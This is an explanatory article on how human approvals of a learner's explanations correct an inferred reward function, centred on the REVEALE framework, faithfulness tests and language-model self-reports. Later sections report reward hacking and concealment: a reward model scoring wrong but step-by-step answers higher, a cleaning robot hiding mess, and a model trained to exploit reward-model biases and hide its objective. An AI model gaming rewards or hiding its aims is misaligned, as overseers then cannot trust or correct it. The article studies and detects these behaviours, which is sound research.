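# Human feedback on a learner's explanations: how approvals and choices correct an inferred objective

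## Why would a learner ask a human to check its explanation?

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants, usually from their behaviour or stated preferences. These methods exist because goals are hard to write down. To specify good driving, an engineer would have to list everything that matters on the road and assign each item a weight. *Learning from humans* (Jordan Alexander, The Gradient, 2018) gives the example of specifying exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. A program could instead estimate these weights from recordings of good drivers, but the recordings usually fit several sets of weights and don't show which one the drivers were acting on.

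One remedy is for the program, called the learner, to explain the objective it has inferred and let a person, called the overseer, accept or correct its explanations. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, built the fullest version of this idea, a framework called REVEALE (reward verification and re-alignment using explanations).

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

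A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies this rule, and a program searches for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem and the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They regarded the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transfer is the main attraction. A program that has a driver's objective can compute what to do on an unfamiliar road, where merely copying the driver's movements would give it little guidance.

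Reward functions usually work through features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as whether a dog is present or how fast the car is moving. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … ,

where s is the situation, each φ is a feature and each w is the weight on it. A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of situations produced by acting, and its reward R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the way.

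Ng and Russell observed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and they called this degeneracy. The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good and so fits any behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that people can do the same thing for different reasons. They add that a wrong reward function is tolerable for imitating someone, as long as it produces the right behaviour, but not for learning what that person wants. Better algorithms have not removed the problem, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the task of inferring rewards from behaviour as fundamentally ill-posed.

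### Four reward functions for one set of drivers

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a self-driving car. In its training data, the driver always stops when a person crosses the street with dogs. Dogs seldom go out without people, so the data contain no dog on its own. Four reward functions fit this data, and all give the same penalty for failing to stop in the recorded situation. R1 rewards stopping for pedestrians and ignores dogs. R2 rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs, R3 for pedestrians or dogs, and R4 for every object, including leaves and plastic bags. R3 is the intended reward, the one that captures what the overseer wants.

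The table shows what the car would do under each reward function, assuming that each one also gives a little credit for progress so that the car keeps moving when stopping earns nothing.

| Situation | R1 | R2 | R3 (intended) | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with dogs (in the data) | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| Dog alone | drives on | drives on | stops | stops |
| Pedestrian alone | stops | drives on | stops | stops |
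| Plastic bag | drives on | drives on | drives on | stops |

Real driving data would include many people without dogs, which would quickly rule out R2. R1 would be harder to rule out, because lone dogs are rare and R1 looks sensible until one appears. Even a recording of a lone dog would not settle the matter, because R3 and R4 both stop for it. Telling those two apart would take an example with a plastic bag.

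### Bayes' rule and ranked trajectories

A learner can keep track of such rivals by giving each a probability. Bayes' rule for rewards is

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R),

where D is the data. P(R) is the prior, the probability of a reward function before the data come in. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these data if R were the overseer's reward function. Their product, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. The reward function with the highest posterior probability is the learner's inferred objective.

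The likelihood needs a model of how people behave. REVEALE uses data in the form of ranked pairs of trajectories, τ1 ≻ τ2, meaning that τ1 is the better of the two, and takes its likelihood from Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They in turn adopted the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

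P(τ1 ≻ τ2 | R) = exp(βR(τ1)) / (exp(βR(τ1)) + exp(βR(τ2))).

For a whole dataset, the learner multiplies these probabilities over all the pairs. This formula is faster to compute than earlier Bayesian methods, which had to work out the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function before scoring it, because it only requires adding up rewards along two trajectories. The number β expresses how reliably people choose the better option. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar choice model for a person's actions, in which a very large β describes a perfectly rational chooser and a β near zero describes a person whose choices have nothing to do with the reward.

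Suppose stopping for the pedestrian with dogs earns a total of 0, driving on earns −2, and β is 1. The model then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, that a person ranks the stopping trajectory higher. The probability would be 0.5 if β were 0 and above 0.9999 if β were 5.

Suppose the learner starts with five equally probable candidates: R1 to R4 and the reward that is zero everywhere. The zero reward gives each ranking a likelihood of 0.5, while R1 to R4 each give it 0.88. The probability of the zero reward therefore falls from 0.20 to about 0.12 after one ranking and to below 0.001 after ten. Rankings therefore rule out this degenerate answer, unlike plain demonstrations. But they cannot distinguish R1 to R4, whose probabilities rise together to almost exactly a quarter each and would stay there after ten thousand more rankings of the same kind.

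These calculations are only as accurate as the model of human choice they use. Skalse and Abate point out that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is far too complex for a simple formula, and that a wrong formula could lead the learner to unsound conclusions about the reward.

### Reward ambiguity

Mahmud and colleagues define reward ambiguity as proportional to the size of the set of reward functions consistent with the evidence. For ranked data, this set contains every reward function under which the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair receives more reward than the lower-ranked one. If there are finitely many candidates, ambiguity is the number of them in the set, which is four for the car. If the weights can take any value, ambiguity is the volume of the set.

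When the weights are continuous, more data can add no information. For example, a reward function might have just two weights, w_p for driving past a pedestrian and w_d for driving past a dog, with stopping earning zero. If every recorded encounter involves both a pedestrian and a dog, each ranking of "stop" over "drive on" yields the same inequality, w_p + w_d < 0. The first ranking rules out half of the plane of possible weights, and later ones rule out nothing more. The remaining half includes (−10, 0), under which only the pedestrian matters, (0, −10), under which only the dog matters, and (−5, −5). Mahmud and colleagues call this pattern, in which two features always occur together, a spurious feature correlation, and their experiments with larger datasets ran into the same limit.

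*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which parts of a reward function remain undetermined even with unlimited data. It treats a data source as a function from reward functions to observations, so no amount of data from that source can distinguish two reward functions that produce identical observations. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories place no constraint on the reward for unreachable steps, which are steps that can never occur in the environment that produced the data. For example, if no dog ever walks alone in a town, comparisons from that town are compatible with any reward for driving past a lone dog.

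The same theorem allows potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The function Φ assigns each situation a number, which is the same for all starting situations, and γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Along a complete trajectory, the additions cancel except for a constant, so shaping is mostly harmless. It moves reward earlier or later without changing which trajectory is better.

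Ambiguity is harmless as long as every remaining reward function leads to acceptable behaviour. A car that never left the town could run on R1 for years without incident. The danger arises when the surroundings change, which is the situation inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to handle well.

When more of the same data would not help, a different kind sometimes can. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources reduces ambiguity when each settles something the other leaves open, but they also found that most of the usual sources leave similar things open within a single environment. They recommend data from several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach. The learner chooses the conditions under which an expert demonstrates the task, which makes sense when rearranging the environment is much easier than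 getting more of the expert's time. For the car, this would mean staging encounters with loose dogs in traffic. Mahmud and colleagues observe that demonstrating certain trajectories is often infeasible or risky, and that nobody can foresee every novel situation.

### Asking about the objective

The overseer can instead ask the learner to explain its reward in a situation that the data already cover, such as a dog with a person. If the learner has inferred R2, its explanation will show a low weight for the dog itself. The overseer can then object straight away, without having thought of loose dogs beforehand and without anyone putting a dog in the road.

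REVEALE turns this into a loop. The learner first infers the most probable reward function from the ranked trajectories. For each of a set of test states (situations chosen for checking), it then shows the overseer the reward and a score for each feature's influence on it. The overseer approves or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the learner draws another reward function from its posterior and shows the explanation based on that function, and the overseer picks the better of the two explanations. In simple domains, the overseer can supply the correct scores instead. The learner updates its posterior using the answers, infers a new best reward function and explains again, until the overseer approves every explanation.

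Some indirect evidence suggests that human input becomes more useful when people know what the learner currently believes. Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen in which a robot had to help cook one of four recipes without being told which. When the simulated human considered the robot's beliefs in choosing actions, and the robot interpreted those actions accordingly, the pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time. When the human acted as an expert who ignored what the robot might be inferring, they cooked the right recipe 46% of the time. Both results are for a simulated human who chooses fairly reliably (β = 5) and are based on the assumption that the human can work out the robot's beliefs by watching it. Real people often can't, which is a reason for the robot to state its beliefs.

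The other reason to ask about objectives is to save human effort, which is also a concern in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too large or too hard for people to check directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and was mainly concerned with the volume of work. In its example of an office-cleaning robot, the ideal measure of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Training therefore relies on signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can satisfy these by sweeping the mess under the rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people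 at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed many scalable oversight protocols, but these are rarely in routine use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using one in production.

Judging an objective might take less effort than judging actions because one objective governs many actions. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, too many for a passenger to review. Yet two well-chosen facts about its reward function, that dogs count without people and that plastic bags do not count at all, are enough to single out R3 from the four candidates. Amodei and colleagues list a related option, distant supervision, in which people provide information about a system's decisions in aggregate instead of grading them one at a time. Paul Christiano similarly argues in Arbital's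 *Learn policies or goals?* that data about human goals are easier to obtain than feedback on many of an AI's decisions, and that a learner with plenty of such data may need only enough approvals to confirm a few general hypotheses.

The saving depends on two unstated assumptions in the car example. The explanation has to describe the reward function that the learner really uses, and the overseer has to recognise a wrong one. Recognising a wrong one is easy when the features are dogs and pedestrians, but may be very hard when they have no everyday meaning. Approving the objective also doesn't make the learner more competent. A car with exactly the right reward function will still hit a dog that its cameras fail to detect.

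## What can a learner show of its objective, and is it accurate?

A learned reward function is a list of weights or a neural network, and few overseers could judge one by looking at it, so the learner has to translate it into something readable. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, sort these translations into two kinds. Feature-space explanations describe the features and how much each one counts. Policy-space explanations show the behaviour the reward function produces.

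### Describing features or showing behaviour

The most complete feature-space explanation is the reward function itself, with every feature and every weight. Sanneman and Shah warn that a long list is hard to keep in mind and that the features of a deep network may mean nothing to a person. Even someone who understands all the weights may be unable to predict what a robot would do. A learner can shorten the list by showing only the heaviest features, or by merging several features into a broader concept, such as "road safety" for potholes and accident history. Both shortcuts can hide an error. If the self-driving car lists only its two heaviest features, an overseer can't tell whether it gives dogs a small weight or none.

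In policy space, the learner can demonstrate the best trajectory under its reward function, or the worst, or one that makes its goal easy to guess. When there are too many situations to demonstrate, a policy summary shows what the learner would do in the few that matter most. One measure of how much a situation matters is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the learner expects after taking action a in situation s, and the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. An empty road scores low because little depends on the next action, while the moment before a possible collision scores high. Sanneman and Shah also count reward decomposition as a policy-space method. It splits Q into one part per feature, so the display for a detour might read +3 for safety and −1 for travel time.

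Demonstrations need no vocabulary of features, so Sanneman and Shah expected them to work better in complex domains and feature lists to work better in simple ones. But demonstrations, like the driving data, may fit all of R1 to R4, which is a drawback for correcting an objective. Jenner and Gleave (2022) raise a practical problem in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Someone must train a policy on the reward function before there is any behaviour to show, and this can take a lot of compute. If the policy then behaves badly, the training may be at fault rather than the reward function. REVEALE uses feature-space explanations, which avoid both problems.

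### Gradients, saliency maps and LIME

The list of feature scores in a REVEALE explanation is a feature attribution. Mahmud and colleagues tried three ways of computing the scores. The gradient lists the derivative of the reward with respect to each feature:

dR/dφ = (∂R/∂φ₁, ∂R/∂φ₂, …).

Each entry is the rate at which the reward rises or falls as that feature increases. A saliency map keeps only the size of each entry:

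|dR/dφ| = (|∂R/∂φ₁|, |∂R/∂φ₂|, …).

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works without derivatives. It samples situations s′ near the test state, computes their rewards and fits a linear approximation,

R(s′) ≈ b + a₁φ₁(s′) + a₂φ₂(s′) + … ,

whose coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on serve as the scores.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂R/∂φ₁ is w₁, so the gradient is the list of weights at every test state. LIME recovers the same list because a linear fit to a linear function is exact. For the car, this list contains more information than the recorded rankings. REVEALE's version of the problem, a test domain called DogWalk, has separate features for a pedestrian, a dog, the two together and harmless objects. The table gives one possible set of weights for each of the four reward functions, with a penalty of 2 for driving on. The +2 entries stop the penalty from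 counting twice when a pedestrian and a dog are both present.

| | Pedestrian | Dog | Both together | Harmless object | Total for pedestrian with dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| R3 (intended) | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| R4 | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

The rankings depend only on the last column, which is the same in every row. A gradient explanation consists of the other columns, which differ between rows.

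Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single gradient explanation written by the overseer removes all ambiguity about a linear reward. But to write one, the overseer must give the exact score for every feature, which amounts to specifying the reward function by hand, the task reward learning is meant to avoid.

Saliency maps are less informative because they discard the signs. Suppose a robot crosses a grid that contains a goal and some lava, and its reward function is one of these:

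R_avoid = 1 · goal − 5 · lava

R_seek = 1 · goal + 5 · lava

The two reward functions have gradients of (1, −5) and (1, 5), but the saliency map is (1, 5) for both. An overseer who approves this map because lava ought to matter would therefore also approve it for a robot that heads for lava. The reward shown beside the attribution would reveal the sign if the test state contained lava, since it would be −5 under one function and +5 under the other. But in REVEALE's LavaLand domain, the test states come from the training data, which contain no lava.

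Proposition 4 of Mahmud and colleagues shows that even if the overseer supplies a perfect saliency map for an intended reward with weights w\*, the signs of the weights remain undetermined. Every set of weights with |w| = |w\*| fits, so with d features, up to 2^d linear reward functions remain (fewer if some weights are zero). Three features leave up to 8 candidates, and twenty leave up to about a million. This is still far fewer than the infinitely many that were possible before the explanation. Rankings can then settle the signs for features that vary in the data, but not the sign of lava's weight if no recorded trajectory crossed any lava. The same loss of signs undermined saliency feedback about dogs in the DogWalk experiment.

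If the reward function is a neural network, its gradient can change from one situation to the next, and LIME may then disagree with it. For example, a reward might ignore speed up to 50 km/h and fall by 1 for every km/h above that. At 45 km/h, the gradient with respect to speed is 0. If LIME samples speeds evenly between 35 and 55 km/h and weights them equally, its slope is about −0.16, because some of the samples lie above 50. Both numbers correctly describe the reward near 45 km/h, but an overseer would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that the car incurs no penalty for speeding.

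### Equivalent reward functions that look different

Reward functions can also look very different and still favour the same behaviour. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward, can change every number the overseer sees. For example, a corridor might have four squares, A, B, C and a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. The table shows the effect of shaping when Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.9.

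| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.2 |
| B to C | 0 | 1.1 |
| C to goal | 1 | 2.0 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.7 |
| C back to B | 0 | −0.8 |

Walking straight from A to the goal earns a discounted total of 0.81 under the original reward and 3.81 after shaping. Every other route from A to the goal also gains 3, so the ranking of the routes stays the same. An overseer who sees only the shaped version might still reject it because they think the robot should earn reward only for reaching the goal.

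Jenner and Gleave propose to simplify a reward function before anyone looks at it, a step they call preprocessing. Among all the reward functions that are equivalent to the learned one, r, a program searches for the one that is easiest to read:

r′ = argmin J(r̂), over all r̂ equivalent to r.

J is a proxy for how hard a reward function is to read. One version is the average size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. By this measure, the original corridor reward in the table scores 0.2 per step and the shaped one scores 1.16. Another penalizes jumps between consecutive rewards, which favours smooth trends. Jenner and Gleave count two functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. They represent Φ as a table or a small neural network and adjust it by gradient descent. The method only needs to evaluate the learned reward function, so it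 works whatever the function's internal form.

Jenner and Gleave first tested preprocessing on simple hand-made rewards in a ten-by-ten grid, after disguising the rewards with shaping that was sometimes random. It recovered something close to the original rewards. It worked less well on rewards that algorithms had learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations. These remained hard to read in the grid, and in a second task, in which a car has to climb a hill, they became simpler but stayed noisy. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward, because preprocessing would have removed it if it came only from shaping. If so, preprocessing helps an overseer even when the result is messy, because it removes differences that don't matter and lets the overseer focus on those that might.

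A looser definition of equivalence would remove more of the noise. For instance, a program could move reward between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stayed the same. But this change preserves the best policy only while the probabilities of those outcomes stay fixed, so allowing it could hide the errors that appear when a learner moves to new surroundings. Rescaling is safer because multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changes the order of policies. For linear rewards, REVEALE allows for rescaling by comparing explanations with cosine similarity, which depends only on the proportions between scores. The attributions (1, −5) and (2, −10) therefore count as identical.

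### Explanations in words

Attributions are useful only if the overseer understands the features. A network that scores essays or computer code has no short list of such features, so researchers have turned to explanations in ordinary language. Unlike a gradient, which is computed directly from the reward function, these explanations come from a language model that may produce plausible text whether or not it matches the reward.

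An explanation may misdescribe the learner's objective, or it may accurately describe a bad one. These faults have different consequences, but they can be hard to tell apart because the overseer sees only the explanation.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good objective | The overseer approves, and nothing needs to change | The overseer may reject a good objective |
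| Bad objective | The overseer can reject it, and the learner can look for another | The overseer may approve a bad objective |

Rejecting an explanation can correct the learner's objective only if the explanation describes that objective accurately. If the car ignores dogs but its text generator writes that it stops for them, the overseer has nothing to object to. If the car does stop for dogs but the text omits them, a rejection counts as evidence against the correct reward function. If the rejection only retrains the text generator, the explanations will improve but the car's driving won't change.

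Faithfulness therefore needs its own test, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one based on prediction. An observer sees a model's answer to a question and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question, once with the model's explanation and once without. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions more accurate. In the car example, an overseer who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what happens when a dog appears alone.

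### Testing a reason by editing the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test explanations by intervention. They study reward models, which are networks that learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers and so guide its training. The procedure begins with a question and two answers, one of which the reward model has scored higher. A second model, the explainer, proposes a reason for the difference. A third model checks that the behaviour named in the reason is present in the higher-scored answer and weaker or absent in the other. An editing model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. Finally, the reward model scores the edited versions. For a reason m, a lower-scored answer y_L and a higher-scored answer y_H, the changes are

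Δ_add = r(y_L with m added) − r(y_L),

Δ_remove = r(y_H with m removed) − r(y_H).

The reason passes both tests if Δ_add is above zero and Δ_remove is below zero.

In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason one answer is better is that it responds directly before giving context. When the editing model added a plain statement that cattle cannot fly to the start of the weaker answer, its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct response out of the opening of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The reason passed the test, but the example also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The weaker answer contained a muddled sentence that described cattle as having wings, so the new opening made the answer clearer and more correct as well as more direct, and some of the gain may have come from those other improvements.

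He and colleagues used the test results to train better explainers. They first trained open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to imitate reasons written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The explainers then proposed several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs of answers, and further training raised the probability of reasons that had passed both tests relative to those that had not. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o and an earlier contrastive method, which picks its reasons from a fixed list of attributes. The table shows the share of reasons that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three reasons per pair. Ranges cover the three explainers.

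| Source of the reasons | FsfairX reward model | Skywork reward model | RM-Mistral reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contrastive method | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainers after imitation only | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
| Explainers after training on test results | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Training on the results helped with every reward model, though some improvement was to be expected because training and evaluation used the same kind of test. More than half of the reasons still failed. The standard is also lenient, since any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests by chance. A pass is therefore only modest evidence for any single reason, and the size of the change matters too.

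The reasons were much better at telling the two answers apart. He and colleagues gave a judge model one reason at a time and asked which answer the reason favoured. For the 4-billion-parameter explainer on FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scored answer 92% of the time, although only 48% of that explainer's reasons passed both editing tests. Many reasons therefore named a real difference between the answers, but not one the reward model responded to, as far as the edits could show. An overseer could easily find such a reason convincing, since the higher-scored answer does have the quality it names.

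A reason can also pass both tests and still describe something nobody should want to reward. One problem was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. RM-Mistral gave a score of 4.8 to an answer that worked through several steps to reach 24, and 2.4 to an answer that only gave 4. The explainer's reason was that the first answer provides a step-by-step solution. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation therefore appears faithful, and it shows that RM-Mistral rewards the look of mathematical work even when the work is wrong.

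To find more cases like this, He and colleagues looked for pairs in which the reward model disagreed with human preferences and kept only the reasons that passed both tests. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six suspicious patterns, including padding, overly formal wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. They then inserted such patterns into answers that people had rejected and retrained the reward model to keep scoring the preferred answers higher. RM-Mistral's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The human judgement came from existing preferences between answers, and nobody approved or rejected the explanations.

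### Do language models describe their own objectives accurately?

A language model could also describe its own objective, without a separate explainer. To check the description, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such models by training GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary shoppers. Each shopper had random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes. One shopper, Macbeth, was choosing a flat, and his weights covered attributes such as ceiling height and floor area. The models were trained on 50 choices per shopper and were never given the weights. This setup is close to REVEALE's setting with a linear reward.

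The researchers estimated the weights that the models had learned from a further set of choices. They then asked the models for the weights directly, in separate conversations so that the models couldn't infer them from their earlier choices. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the preference training, it was 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the main explanation. Still, even GPT-4o's reports accounted for less than a third of the variation in the learned weights.

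Training the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers made their reports more accurate for the other half, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. When GPT-4o chose for new characters using its own assumptions about their tastes, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found for people describing their own choices.

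Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and scored the two faults separately. They measured how closely the model's objective matched the target by correlating the target weights with the weights behind its choices, and called this decision performance. Faithfulness, the correlation between the weights behind the choices and the weights the model reports, measures how accurately the model describes its objective. Early in training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.82 for decisions and only 0.25 for faithfulness. Later it scored 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

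An overseer who questioned the early version would have received a poor description of a largely correct objective, and might have rejected it for that reason. Smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, described their objectives even less accurately. Their choices matched the target at about 0.9, but their faithfulness scores were negative, so their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. Larger models also did better in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), where ten models were asked to make a small edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. The larger ones were much more likely to find an edit that worked, but the researchers still advise testing such explanations before relying on them.

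Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true weights, so a model's reports can't be checked against them. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of faithfulness inside the network. They measured how much each trained component contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. In faithful models, both choices and reports depended most on layer 38 of 64. In unfaithful models, the reports still depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49, which suggests that the reports were based on the wrong part of the network. The average similarity between the two patterns of contribution was 0.34 for 32 faithful models and 0.08 for 32 unfaithful ones. The groups overlapped, so the measure can't establish whether a single model is faithful.

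An accurate report doesn't prove that a model has inspected its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models appeared to predict labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. In another experiment, four open models were asked to detect tampering with their internal states, and they often reported it when researchers had changed only the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett's team had strong controls against guessing from the input, but point out that the models might have stored facts about their preferences during training instead of examining them when asked. Accuracy matters more to an overseer than how the model achieves it, but the mechanism becomes important when the overseer asks about an objective that nobody can check, because a shortcut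 that worked in the tests might not work there.

Reports are harder still to obtain from models that have learned to conceal something. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, taught a model to admit factual errors and found that it then also disclosed hidden aims, although these came from its instructions and not from training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained known habits into many copies of a language model, then trained one small add-on to make each copy describe its own. They attached the add-on to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models and to hide this. Across 100 questions, the model disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on. It never disclosed the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models, so an overseer could reject all 16 behaviours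 and leave that objective in place.

Another approach is to train a separate role to describe the assistant's behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares a network with the assistant that talks to users, but its training rewards only correct answers about what the assistant did or would do. On tests for flattery, lying, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour, the observer averaged 0.907, while asking the assistant directly averaged 0.776. The score is the probability that a method rates a random case of the behaviour as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's network helps.

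The observer's answers are about particular behaviours, and the tests did not require it to state a general objective. Its training keeps the assistant's behaviour close to the original so that the descriptions stay true. Correcting the observer therefore makes the descriptions more accurate, but changing the assistant's objective would take a separate step.

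## How does an approval or a rejection change the objective?

An overseer's answer corrects the learner's objective only if the learner uses it to revise the reward function. REVEALE does so by treating each answer as evidence about the reward, alongside the ranked trajectories. Researchers had already tried something similar with classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories.

### Correcting a classifier's reasons

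As with the self-driving car, several rules can fit a classifier's training data. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the records had received better care.

Ross and colleagues let a person mark the features that should not influence a prediction. They then train the classifier to minimize

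loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (A_d · g_d)²,

where g_d is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to feature d. A_d is 1 if the person marked that feature and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The full formula uses the logarithm of the output and adds a standard term that keeps the network's weights small.) Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over an outright ban because people's marks may be imprecise.

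One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Marking the patches as irrelevant brought accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

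When nobody can say in advance which features are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train a series of classifiers, each penalized for using the features that earlier ones relied on most. An expert can then choose among several accurate classifiers that rely on different features, much as a REVEALE overseer chooses between explanations.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) turns the correction of reasons into a dialogue called explanatory interactive learning. In each round, the classifier picks an example, predicts its label and uses LIME to show which parts of the example influenced the prediction. If the label and the reasons are both right, the user has nothing to correct. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have counted. The program then makes copies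 of the example, with the same label but random values in those parts, and retrains the classifier on them.

Adding one such copy of each training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82% on images of clothing with similar grey patches, and adding three copies raised it to 85%. The corrections came from a simulated user who never made mistakes.

In another of their tests, every image that satisfied one rule about its colours also satisfied a second rule, so the labels could not be used to tell the rules apart. Corrections moved one classifier, which favoured using few features, towards whichever rule the simulated user treated as correct. They had little effect on another classifier, which lacked this preference and could keep using both rules. The effect of feedback about reasons therefore depends partly on the kind of model being corrected.

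Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the approach to plant disease. Their network distinguished healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones with 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because some infected leaves look healthy to the eye. The network's explanations showed that it was relying on the gel under the leaves. Correcting the explanations lowered accuracy on the original kind of images to 95%, which on its own would suggest that the corrections did harm. But when the researchers overwrote the background with average values from the whole image, the corrected network scored 82%, while the uncorrected one scored 50%, no better than guessing. When they used average values from the background alone, the gap was smaller, at 87% against 81%.

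In these experiments, the corrections removed features that should not count. For the car, such a correction could fix R4, which stops for plastic bags, but not R1, which ignores dogs. REVEALE's feedback covers the whole list of scores, so it can also reveal a missing feature.

Feedback can also come from a model instead of a person. In *Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), a second model, called a critic, rates an explanation by how well it helps the critic do the same task. This can improve a classifier whose task has known answers, but a critic with no information about what the overseer wants could not choose between R1 and R3.

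### REVEALE's algorithm

Mahmud and colleagues call their algorithm iterative learning and verification. It begins with the ranked trajectories D, a set of test states and an empty store of feedback, C. The test states come from the recorded data, either at random or because the overseer considers them important. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. The learner computes its posterior from D and C and takes the most probable reward function.
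2. At each test state, it shows the overseer the reward and the feature scores that this function produces.
3. The overseer answers yes or no to each explanation.
4. After a yes, the learner adds the explanation to C as if the overseer had written it.
5. After a no, the overseer either supplies the correct explanation or compares the rejected one with an alternative, which the learner generates from another reward function drawn from the posterior. The learner adds the result to C.
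6. If the overseer approved every explanation, the learner keeps the reward function and stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

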